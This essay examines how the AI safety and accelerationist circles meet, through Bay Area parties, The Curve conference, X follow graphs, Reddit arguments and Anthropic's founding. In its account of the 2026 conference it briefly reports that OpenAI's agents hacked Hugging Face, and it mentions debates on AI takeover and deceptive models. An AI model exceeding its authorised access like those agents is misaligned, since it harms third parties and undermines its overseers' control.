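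Even so, he probably would not have thought of himself as exceptional if dozens of his colleagues lived with accelerationists or met them every week. Close friendships between the circles therefore seem to be rare, and a few people seem to account for many of them. In that case, the connection would shrink noticeably if two or three of those people moved away or lost interest.

Casual contact is probably much more common. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who has worked on AI and moves in these social circles, recalled meeting a senior person from a well-known AI start-up at a party in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), a talk before a private screening of the film. This person put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 50 percent. Asked why they worked there, they said that in the meantime they got to have a nice house and car.

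Nielsen had also had several milder versions of this conversation, and many conversations with people in AI who sincerely thought safety was a minor problem. Many people at the screening worked on AI too. So people with very different opinions about the danger meet socially in the Bay Area. But nothing in Nielsen's account suggests that the guest with the nice house and car belonged to either circle.

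Large parties are especially poor evidence of a special connection, because a big enough crowd will include almost every kind of person in the industry. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of the people in the Bay Area's AI scene belong to the safety circle and 2 percent are accelerationists. If a group of *n* people comes together at random, the probability that it includes at least one of each is

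1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ + 0.88ⁿ.

The two subtracted terms are the probability that nobody from the safety circle is there and the probability that no accelerationist is. The last term adds back the probability that both groups are missing, which was subtracted twice. The chance that both groups are present is about 8 percent for a house of 8 people, about 43 percent for a house of 30, roughly the size of Ngo's, and more than 99 percent for a party of 300.

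With these numbers, a reporter would learn almost nothing from finding both sides at a nightclub, but finding both in many small houses would be surprising. Housemates don't come together at random, and if people prefer to live with those who agree with them, mixed houses will be rarer than the formula predicts.

### What reporters notice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from journalists and interviewers, who need interesting scenes and people willing to talk. The Fader and MusicTech, which cover music, wrote about "Keep AI Open" because Grimes was playing. A weekly dinner where a safety researcher and an accelerationist investor discuss their children's schools would probably never appear in print, so published accounts may miss the most ordinary kind of contact between the two circles.

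VICE's writer flew from New York to San Francisco for the Land party with a friend, who had received the invitation the day before. The high point of the evening was an onstage conversation between Land and Yarvin, who had never met before. The friend later boasted that he had suggested the conversation to the host. If that is true, the writer's own companion helped bring about one of the most memorable scenes in the article.

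A story about two warring camps can make them look more separate than they are. When Hsu was interviewing people for a documentary with the working title "Dreamers and Doomers", he introduced Nixon as the first of the dreamers. Nixon replied that he had lots of love for both perspectives and that the doomers were in many ways the true dreamers, since they expected far more from the technology than he did.

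Journalists who spend a long time in these communities are more likely to see ordinary life. Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed about San Francisco's AI factions, calls this kind of reporting an "anthropology of disruption". But they still depend on who invites them and who agrees to talk.

No survey appears to have asked residents of Bay Area group houses which circle, if any, their housemates belong to. A useful survey would start from as complete a list of houses as possible and ask every resident the same questions, including the many who don't give interviews and have never been to a themed party.

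## The Curve, a conference that invites both sides

The Curve is a conference that has been held in Berkeley every autumn since 2024. Its organisers deliberately invite people who disagree about AI, so it is one of the few places where members of the AI safety circle and accelerationists are known to spend a whole weekend together.

### Lighthaven and the organisers

The Curve takes place at Lighthaven, a converted hotel owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Accelerationists who attend are therefore visiting a rationalist venue. Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes a cluster of houses where many sessions took place in rooms the size of a living room.

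Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with rationalists, advertised the first meeting in *Open Thread 352*. He credited it to the team behind Manifold and its sister organisation Manifund. Manifold is a website where people bet on future events, and is unrelated to Hsu's podcast of the same name. In a pitch to sponsors, The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, the organisers promised "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike".

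The first Curve partly inspired the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank that Steve Newman, Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Rachel Weinberg founded. The institute ran the 2025 conference with Manifund and is the only host named for 2026.

The two attendance figures in circulation for 2025 are the planned and actual numbers. The organisers planned for 250 people when they opened applications (Golden Gate Institute for AI, *The Curve 2025*, 2025). The institute's newsletter, Second Thoughts, later reported in *Reflections on The Curve* that 350 had attended, and Pariser's estimate is about the same. The first meeting also exceeded its plan, with 220 guests instead of 150. For October 2026, Pariser (2026) says only that a few hundred people came, in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*.

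The Curve is invitation-only, but anyone can apply for an invitation. The organisers say they choose guests to mix views, expertise and influence, and on their page for the 2026 meeting, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, they tell applicants to expect "Accelerationists and safety advocates". An individual ticket cost between $450 and $1,200, with discounts for people who couldn't afford it. Guests are also supposed to believe that AI will transform the world and to be working to shape it. That leaves out people who think AI is a fad, and probably most of the anonymous posters who made up much of e/acc.

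### How many of the speakers are accelerationists

The organisers list 50 guests from 2024 and 2025 in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* and 88 speakers on the 2026 page. Both lists give affiliations but not opinions, so classifying people requires looking at both their jobs and what they have argued in public.

Only two of the 88 speakers in 2026 are clear accelerationists. Matt Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, and Neil Chilson holds the same position at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that argues for light regulation of new technology. A more generous count would add three people:

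- Tyler Cowen, an economist who argued against a pause in 2023
- Anjney Midha, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who criticised SB 1047, the California safety bill
- Kevin Frazier, a law professor who wants federal law to override most state AI laws

All three have opposed particular restrictions, but that is some way short of wanting almost none.

Chilson is again a clear case on the earlier list. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, is a possible second. Neither list includes Verdon or Andreessen.

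| Guests listed | Names | Clear accelerationists | Generous count | Safety circle, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2026 | 88 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

The figures in the last column are minimums. The 2026 figure includes Yoshua Bengio, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute and Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. It leaves out most of the 12 speakers who work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI's foundation. Most of the other speakers are officials, academics, journalists, union leaders and novelists.

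The generous count for 2026 would rise to six with Sriram Krishnan, who had been the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and, before that, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The Golden Gate Institute for AI announced him as a speaker on its home page before the meeting, but he is not on the later list of 88, so he may have dropped out.

Accelerationists therefore made up between 2 and 7 percent of the named speakers in 2026. Their share of all guests could be higher, since the organisers publish only some of the names and are unlikely to list people who post anonymously. But even using the higher figure, the safety circle had at least three times as many named speakers as the accelerationists.

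Two people can also be on the same guest list without meeting. At a conference of 350 people, someone who talks to 40 meets about one in nine of the others.

### What guests said about the 2025 meeting

The most direct account of relations between the two camps is *The Future and Its Friends* (Ball, 2025), written after the 2025 meeting. Ball wrote that the meeting was full of "friends of the future", some accelerationists and some "safetyists". He thought they ought to be allies, but they saw themselves as rivals in "an arm wrestle on the verge of becoming a fistfight". He tried to work out which side he was on and couldn't. Ball sits on the Golden Gate Institute's advisory board, so he had reason to flatter the event, which makes his admission that the guests were divided more credible.

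Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *A Coalition For The Future* that many private conversations at The Curve were about federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. The proposed deal would give the safety side federal safety rules for the most advanced models and rid the accelerationists of many of the state AI laws they detest. Leicht met few people who would have refused it.

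Yet the two sides did not trust each other to keep such a bargain. Many guests had fought on opposite sides over SB 1047 and remembered how ugly it got. Some wondered whether they could get a better result by tricking the other camp. Leicht wrote that the guests were not "one tribe or one clique", which comes close to denying that the two circles are one milieu. In the weeks after the conference, a public call to prohibit superintelligence and angry posts about Anthropic renewed the hostility, though Krishnan and some safety advocates also had a more civil exchange.

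Other guests were more positive. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that AI will end in catastrophe, wrote that every substantive conversation had made him feel smarter. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, was struck by how often "doomers" and "bloomers" started from the same facts and favoured similar measures, such as more transparency from AI companies. Both remarks come from Second Thoughts, the newsletter of an organiser who asked a few guests for comments, so the collection is unlikely to include anyone who had a bad time.

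Joe Allen, who also contributed to the collection, belongs to neither circle. He writes for War Room, the show hosted by former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and opposes most AI on religious grounds. He called The Curve "an incubator for ideological mutants" and admitted he had a good time. Pariser reports that Allen's interview was the most crowded session of the conference. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark left thinking that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right might form a coalition, because both fear that AI will badly damage society.

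The debates Pariser describes were largely between people who worry about an AI catastrophe and people who doubt it will come, and they also had little to do with accelerationism. In one, Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI will spread slowly like other technologies, looked for common ground with *AI 2027*'s lead author, whose scenario has AI advancing extremely fast. In another, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued with the journalist Timothy B. Lee about whether a superintelligence could take over the world. Kapoor and Lee are sceptical about how quickly or completely AI will change things, and neither is known for demanding that companies build it faster.

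### The October 2026 meeting

The mood was much darker a year later. Pariser found the guests friendly on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the leader of one lab said the incident had made him substantially more worried about losing control. The idea of slowing AI down had become much more respectable. More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top labs had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

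Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports hearing more than one speaker say that society may need to limit how intelligent an AI system is allowed to become. He thought their apparent agreement was news in itself. But they spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so people who weren't in the room can't tell whether any accelerationist agreed. Clear accelerationists made up only about one in forty of the named speakers, so several people could easily have favoured a cap without any of them being accelerationists.

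### Manifest and the Progress Conference

Lighthaven also hosts events whose organisers don't try to balance the guest list. One is Manifest, a festival for people interested in prediction markets, run by the team that also started The Curve. Manifold's *Come to Manifest 2024* gave an expected attendance of 500 to 700 people that June and told readers, "If you're reading this, you're invited!"

Many guests at Manifest 2024 seem to have been regulars. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024) reports a large overlap between its guests and those of two other Lighthaven events around the same time. It also describes similar topics at all three and a strongly rationalist atmosphere. Another guest, in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), compared the weekend to a cross between a summer camp and a family reunion. Yudkowsky and Hanson, the founders of Overcoming Bias,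 were there.

When the same team wanted a mixed crowd five months later, they picked the guests by hand, which suggests they didn't expect an open invitation at Lighthaven to attract one. But they were also selective because they wanted senior people from labs and government, who might not come to a festival that anyone could join.

The Progress Conference, a harder case, brings together people in "progress studies", a movement that asks why science, technology and the economy advance and how to speed them up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, about the first conference in October 2024, Alexander reports that most of the people he talked to were worried about AI safety, although he had expected the subject to attract accelerationists. Most of them still supported AI, rather awkwardly, out of loyalty to progress in general.

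Alexander warned that he might have drifted towards people who shared his interests, but his account still doesn't fit two separate camps. Many of these guests seem to have held some of each side's views, so anyone counting them as ties between the circles would first have to decide which circle each guest belonged to.

He also attended a session on SB 1047 where lobbyists argued about how California's legislature works. Even the people there whose careers centred on thwarting the bill's author, Scott Wiener, respected him. So people on different sides of that fight were already attending the same session at Lighthaven a month before the first Curve.

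### Whether the guests already knew one another

The Curve was built to bring the two groups together, but its existence doesn't show how often they meet elsewhere. The organisers may have created it because some members of each circle were willing to talk but seldom did. Or the guests may already have known each other, and the conference gave them another place to meet.

The critic is right about Ball, who was already debating one side and socialising with the other before the first Curve. In *The AI Republic of Letters*, a May 2024 issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he mentioned a podcast on which he had discussed SB 1047 with Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, and Steve Newman, who later co-founded the Golden Gate Institute. The three discussed the bill again on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, also before the conference.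 In the same May issue, Ball invited readers to a happy hour for "AI Bloomers" that he was holding with Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigns against AI regulation.

Some of the same people also appear at similar events. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who spoke at The Curve in 2026, moderated a discussion meant to bring together accelerationists, safety advocates and sceptics. One of the speakers was Jason Crawford, who hosts the Progress Conference, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences*.

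At least 12 of the 88 speakers at The Curve in 2026, or about 14 percent, had been to the conference before. Nine of them, including Chilson, Clark and Allen, are on the list of 50 earlier guests. The other three are Leicht, Chaudhry and the journalist Kevin Roose. The true number is probably higher because the earlier list is incomplete. After three years, some guests must know each other through the conference itself.

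Other guests described the mixture of people as new to them. Eric Gastfriend, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasted The Curve with the usual conferences where people reinforce one another's ideas. Sam Hammond, an economist at a conservative think tank, said his biggest surprise was how much the different groups still had to learn from each other. The organisers, who promote the conference for its rare mixture of people, chose both remarks for publication. Hammond was also talking about union leaders and Hollywood actors, not just safety researchers, so his surprise is weak evidence of a gap between the two circles in particular.

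The critic's reply therefore works best for people who work in AI policy. They meet in hearings, on podcasts and in negotiations, and would know one another even if Lighthaven had never opened. But many of them know each other as opponents. The 2026 speakers included both Perault and Alex Bores, the New York legislator, and a committee partly funded by Perault's firm has campaigned against Bores.

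## Who follows and talks to whom on X

People from both circles can read each other on X every day, whereas The Curve lasts one weekend a year. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as the place where people in AI announce new models, job moves and resignations, and then argue about them. AI researchers had gathered there long before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A venue that everyone in an industry uses will produce links between any two of its factions, even those with nothing else in common.

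In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a thread on X about his safety concerns. Axios puts the thread's views at more than 100 million. Many accelerationists must have seen it, but reading a post does not by itself create a social or career tie.

### What a follow shows

A user who follows an account on X asks to see more of its posts. A follow graph shows each account as a point and each follow as an arrow from the follower to the account followed. The direction matters because a thousand accelerationists could follow Yudkowsky without him knowing any of them.

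*Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats a follow as a decision to give someone attention. It describes following as a weaker relationship than reposting or liking, and notes that most users never react to most of the accounts they follow.

The graph does not record why one account follows another. A safety researcher might follow Verdon because they agree with him, want to learn what accelerationists will argue next, or want to make fun of him.

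Quintana-Mathé and colleagues matched 1.1 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and found that living close together predicted follows better than anything else they measured. Age and race mattered quite a lot, and political party relatively little. Most of these people were ordinary voters, and people who argue about AI professionally may behave differently. If the pattern holds for them too, we should expect many follows between the AI safety and accelerationist circles despite their disagreements, because both are concentrated around San Francisco.

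### The 2025 study of AI accounts

For *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025), Brooks used follows to find the people who lead the discussion of AI on X. Brooks started with about 50 hand-picked accounts that seemed firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI, added more accounts based on whom these followed, and then repeated the process.

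Such a search soon reaches film stars and football clubs. To keep it on topic, Brooks had an AI model read up to 1,000 posts from each account and score their relevance to AI. Brooks also removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, reasoning that such popular accounts reveal little about a niche.

Brooks ranked the remaining accounts with an authority score in the style of PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of account *i* is

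score(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ score(*j*)/follows(*j*).

Here *N* is the number of accounts, the sum runs over every account *j* that follows *i*, and follows(*j*) is the number of accounts that *j* follows. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. A follow therefore adds more to an account's score when it comes from a high-scoring account that follows few others. If two followers have the same score, but one follows 10 accounts and the other follows 1,000, the first adds 100 times as much. The formula does not include which side the followers are on, so an accelerationist could earn a high score from admirers, worried safety researchers or both.

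Brooks then collected about 400,000 recent posts from the top 740 or so accounts, an average of 536 per account, with none from before March 2023. An AI model summarised each person's views, and Brooks used the summaries to sort the accounts into five clusters. One cluster is named after P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

| Cluster | Main view |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AI could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can manage the risk |
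| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so the world needs a moratorium |
| Frontier capability maximizers | Larger models are the way to AGI, and developers can solve safety problems as they go |
| Open source democratizers | Companies should release their models openly, and governments should regulate uses of AI |
| Paradigm skeptics | Today's models won't lead to AGI, and present harms deserve more attention |

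The first two clusters roughly match the AI safety circle, but none of the five matches the accelerationists. The capability maximizers probably include many lab employees who never campaign against regulation. The open-source cluster could contain both accelerationists and people who mainly fear that a few companies will control AI.

Accelerationists may have been too few to form their own cluster, which would fit Grace's suspicion in *What is up with e/acc* that the movement barely exists. But the method may also have missed them. Brooks was interested in helping EA-aligned organisations, and an e/acc supporter would probably have started from a different 50 accounts. The limit on followers also excludes Musk and, very likely, Andreessen.

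The study suggests that people with opposing views share an audience on X, since a search that began with one set of accounts led to all five clusters. However, Brooks grouped people by what they wrote, not by whom they follow, and Brooks and Dupuis give no figure for how often members of one cluster follow members of another. Two clusters could both be on the list with no follows between them if the first 50 accounts included some from each. The public repository they link to accompanies a separate analysis of essays about the future of AI, and they do not describe it as containing this figure.

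The results are also rough. A reply under the EA Forum copy of *AI discourse analyzed* describes the work as "fairly low-effort and exploratory". The reply answered a question about Dupuis's half of the project, which compared posts on the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social. But Brooks's half relied just as heavily on AI-generated labels, and Brooks does not report checking them against human readers.

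Dupuis's half gives one reason the two circles might stay on the same network. Bluesky users mostly ridiculed worries about AI safety, and Dupuis saw only hostility there towards Yudkowsky and other well-known safety writers. Someone who wants to discuss superintelligence with people who take it seriously will probably be better received on X, where the accelerationists are.

### The count that is missing

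Nobody appears to have published a count of follows between AI safety and e/acc accounts. Other rankings have the same gap as Brooks's. The news site Digg relaunched in 2026 with an index of 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, built from X's follow data, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Sam Altman ranked first. Such an index can show whom the industry pays attention to, but it doesn't separate the attention of friends from that of opponents.

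A count of follows would also need a baseline. Suppose a list of 740 accounts includes 200 from the safety circle and 20 accelerationists. There are 200 × 20, or 4,000, possible follows from the first group to the second. If the average safety account follows a fifth of everyone on the list, we would expect about 800 of those follows even without any special interest in accelerationists, so finding 800 would not show that the circles are closely connected. Finding 1,600 would show unusual interest, and finding 200 would show that safety people mostly avoid following accelerationists.

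These numbers are invented, but a real study could follow the same steps. It would need to count follows in the other direction separately, because accelerationists may read safety researchers far more than safety researchers read them. It should also compare people who live in the same area, because living near San Francisco could explain what looks like a special connection.

Even then, the researchers would not know why people follow each other. Reposts and mentions would help, since people usually repost what they like but often mention people they are arguing with. *Polarizing Tweets on Climate Change* (2020), for example, found that believers and disbelievers mostly retweeted their own side but mentioned the other side more often than they retweeted it.

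### Conversations with e/acc's founders

Without a count of who follows or talks to whom, the best evidence is a few recorded conversations. In March 2023 Grimes joined Verdon and bayeslord in a live audio room on Twitter. She had been quarrelling with them online and called it "a good natured joust". In the transcript, *grimes v. e/acc* on diyhpl.us, they disagree mainly about manners and tactics.

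Grimes asked the founders to mock Yudkowsky less. She also warned that their posts were frightening people into demanding the regulation that e/acc opposed, and said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for it. Verdon refused, arguing that executives at multibillion-dollar companies listened to Yudkowsky's side, while e/acc was just a few anonymous people who used to work in big tech.

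Bayeslord, one of e/acc's founders, was more conciliatory and said there was nothing wrong with working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Bayeslord praised Anthropic's research into how models work internally and said that many people who had come out of the circle around Yudkowsky's institute were now doing important work.

The conversation is a real tie, and Grimes mentioned other contact, a podcast clip that bayeslord had recently sent her. But she does not represent the safety circle well. She described herself as "pretty anti-doomer" and a huge outsider to Silicon Valley, and she declined to say what anyone should do about AI technically. They spent much of the time discussing Yudkowsky, who does not speak in the transcript. Eight months later Grimes was the DJ at the "Keep AI Open" party, so two of the best-known friendly encounters between the sides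 depend on her.

The founders had recently recorded a longer debate for the podcast Moment of Zen, titled *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. The show notes also list Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, as participants. Objections to e/acc begin 56 minutes in, and the case for AI safety runs from minute 66 to minute 84. Together, these segments take up 28 minutes of a recording that lasts more than two hours.

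Those 28 minutes of face-to-face debate are better evidence of contact than a follow, since the guests had to answer one another, but weaker evidence of a continuing relationship, since they may never speak again. Bayeslord told Grimes that the founders had by then spent thousands of hours in audio rooms. The founders' own accounts of those rooms suggest that they spent most of that time with people who agreed with them.

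Kevin Roose writes in *The Automation Race*, a column published in DT Next, that he at first dismissed e/acc as a fringe novelty, but within a few months Andreessen and other prominent technologists were joining its audio rooms. Andreessen talked with the founders before Grimes did. He later added "e/acc" to his profile and named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his manifesto.

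Two anonymous posters got to know one of the most powerful investors in technology through X, without an introduction. All three are accelerationists. Their connection helps explain how a late-night joke gained wealthy supporters, but it is not evidence that those supporters know people in AI safety.

### Contact through attacks

People can be in constant contact and mostly insult each other. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in arguments about AI on Reddit. It covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit forums between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the forums exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and the other four discuss AI in general.

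After discarding deleted and very short posts, the team used an AI model to label the remaining 336,000 or so as toxic or not, and to identify whom or what they attacked. A post counted as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it was likely to make people leave a discussion. Three researchers had labelled 766 posts by hand as a check. The model flagged 79 percent of the posts they considered toxic, and they agreed with 73 percent of its toxic labels.

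In the forums devoted to the conflict, 30.0 percent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in general forums. In pro-AI forums, 67.2 percent of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while 46.5 percent of those in anti-AI forums attacked people who support it.

Two forums about AI-generated art supplied 99 percent of the pro-AI posts that Zhang and colleagues labelled. Many of the anti-AI posts came from forums for artists or for people fed up with AI-generated images. Less than 4 percent came from AIDangers, the forum whose name comes closest to the AI safety circle's concerns. These groups are not the accelerationists and the safety circle, so the study's results can't be used to estimate how often accelerationists and safety researchers insult each other on X.

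The Reddit figures show that treating contact as friendship can be misleading. A researcher who counted every pair of people in a shared forum as a tie would find supporters and opponents of AI very well connected. The most useful figures come from the two mixed forums, where both sides post, because an insult posted among allies may never reach its target. About a quarter of the posts there were toxic, and 80 percent of the toxic ones attacked one side or the other, which is roughly one post in five. Elsewhere on Reddit, moderators of one anti-AI forum were banning pro-AI users by hand, and some pro-AI users wanted to report their opponents to the site's administrators.

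## The OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic

The most consequential job change by people from the AI safety circle came between December 2020 and February 2021, when a group of senior researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They promised to put safety first, and their company now trains some of the most capable models in the world. Some members of the safety circle think the founders have been speeding up AI development all along.

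### Who the founders were

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a study of how today's leading models came about, names eight people who left OpenAI together. Other counts give seven co-founders.

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah have the clearest earlier ties to AI safety. They sat at neighbouring desks at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and in 2016 they and several others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper turned vague worries about powerful AI into problems machine-learning researchers could work on. In a filmed conversation Anthropic released, one co-founder remembers canvassing about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for it. Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016 and started a safety team there. Olah arrived in 2018 and continued his research on how models work internally.

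Four of the others became known for their work on making models bigger. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor and friend of Amodei's, led the research on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Sam McCandlish also worked on scaling laws. Tom Brown and Ben Mann were the first and second authors on the 2020 paper that introduced the language model GPT-3.

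Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark came to OpenAI from outside AI research. Amodei had worked in international development and then spent five and a half years at the payments company Stripe. At OpenAI she managed technical teams and became vice-president of safety and policy. Clark was a technology journalist until 2016. As OpenAI's policy lead, he worked on its decision to delay the release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by about nine months.

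The group treated scaling as part of its safety work. In the Anthropic film, one founder says they did the scaling work inside the safety team because good forecasts of AI progress would help them persuade others to take the danger seriously. They also wanted models that could learn from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Dario Amodei, Brown and the safety researcher Paul Christiano had published the method in 2017, using simple tasks such as teaching a simulated figure to do a backflip. Language models were still too weak for it, and one founder calls this "the whole reason" for making them larger.

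Their company depends on scaling, so it suits them to remember it this way. But the dates fit, since the safety paper and the RLHF paper both came before GPT-2.

### Why they left

*Anthropic AI*, a page of Matuschak's research notes, quotes a May 2021 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The journalist Karen Hao later reported more personal motives. Some of the group felt that Sam Altman had manipulated them over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, and Dario Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. They were also in a hurry because the scaling laws implied that each new generation of models would cost much more than the last, so starting a competitor would soon be too expensive.

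Most of Anthropic's early employees had already worked together at OpenAI, Google Brain or elsewhere, according to the Future of Life Institute's interview with the founders, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. A group of colleagues therefore moved from one frontier lab to another when Anthropic was founded. Donors from the safety circle supplied much of the first money. In its first funding announcement, which Matuschak also quotes, Anthropic described its goal as research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

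### Remmelt Ellen's charge

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, a supporter of the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued that these researchers "acted as moderate accelerationists". He meant that they repeatedly did things that sped up AI considerably and gave flawed safety reasons for doing them. The charge does not imply that they wanted what accelerationists want.

Ellen begins with the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best chips available, and Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. According to Hao, whose book Ellen relies on heavily, some colleagues argued for growing more gradually, but Amodei insisted.

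The group also showed competitors how to build large language models by publishing the RLHF method, the scaling laws and a detailed paper on GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there about the benefits of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into such models.

This matters only if other companies were unlikely to do the same thing soon, and Ellen thinks they were unlikely to. Google had invented the transformer, the design that all these models use, but its leaders rejected a proposal to train one giant model and changed their minds only when ChatGPT alarmed them. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI, and mostly because of Amodei's group there.

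This is the weakest step in the argument, because nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. Some of Ellen's own evidence also counts against it. The head of Google's research division proposed the giant model, so the idea had a powerful advocate there. GPT also had backers at OpenAI who did not go to Anthropic. Alec Radford had built the first version before Amodei's team joined in, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was keen to scale it up.

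Ellen argues that the founders carried on in the same way at their own company. In March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. The next month, journalists obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic proposed spending $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic then released a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, well ahead of ChatGPT, followed by an early agent that could operate a web browser.

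Ellen also accuses Anthropic of weakening regulation. It opposed the original version of SB 1047 because it wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe rather than enforce safety standards beforehand. It gave the amended bill lukewarm support. His other criticisms concern Anthropic's work for the US military and its relative silence about harms AI is already causing. These may be good reasons to dislike the company, but they have little to do with how fast it develops AI.

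Ellen acknowledges that he wrote a one-sided argument and left out good things that Anthropic's staff have done. He concedes that the founders worried about safety and tried to delay releases, that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, and that its early products were not major advances. People who joined the company later are mostly not his target.

### The replies to Ellen

One reader complained that "accelerationist" suggests e/acc, or even people who want society to collapse, and that Ellen had not defined a moderate accelerationist. Ellen added a definition to his introduction. But someone can meet that definition while publicly begging companies to slow down, so it describes a different group from the people who campaign for faster AI.

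One reader raised the stronger objection that if everyone who feared AI refused to build it, the main effect would be to leave the work to people who don't care about the danger, in return for a small delay. Ellen asked what difference the founders' concern had made in the case of GPT-3. The reader conceded that GPT-3 had sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought it was better for it to come early. If companies had discovered large language models later, they would have had much more powerful chips to train them on, and progress might have come in a sudden leap. Ellen replied that the AI boom had led Nvidia and its suppliers to make more and better chips, but admitted that he didn't know how to model the overall effect.

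Another reader thought that anyone doing any safety work was almost certainly helping, because so little was spent on it. Companies were investing more than $600 billion a year in AI, while spending on safety came to less than $200 million, so doubling safety research would cost about 0.03 percent of the investment in AI. This argument may hold for a typical researcher, but it is much less convincing for Anthropic's founders, because a few papers by a few people can change how whole companies spend their money.

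Tallinn again defended investing in Anthropic by saying the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. An employee who joined in 2021 said many of Ellen's facts were wrong and described having written down in advance what would be grounds for quitting. The employee's reply gave few specific corrections, so it shows that at least one well-informed insider disagreed but does little to settle who was right.

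### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that other labs can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes and have to compete with it for staff. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

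The spread of safety policies is one example of this influence. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. Fletcher and Khan call Anthropic's policy the most serious attempt at self-regulation by any frontier lab, but note that no outside body can enforce it. In the Anthropic film, a founder recalls discussing a more drastic original idea with Christiano in 2022, which was to stop scaling at a certain point until researchers had solved particular safety problems. They settled on a series of thresholds because it seemed odd to set a single limit that someone would later lift.

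Amodei also argues that safety researchers need powerful models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

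Much of the disagreement with Ellen is about how useful the early years were. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If Ellen's guess is right, OpenAI's work, much of it done by Amodei's group, used up at least that much time. Amodei can answer that time was worth far less when there was nothing to study. That is plausible for experiments on deceptive models, but governments could have used those years to prepare laws and hire experts. Amodei makes a related complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ponderous tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

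### Amodei's call for a slower pace

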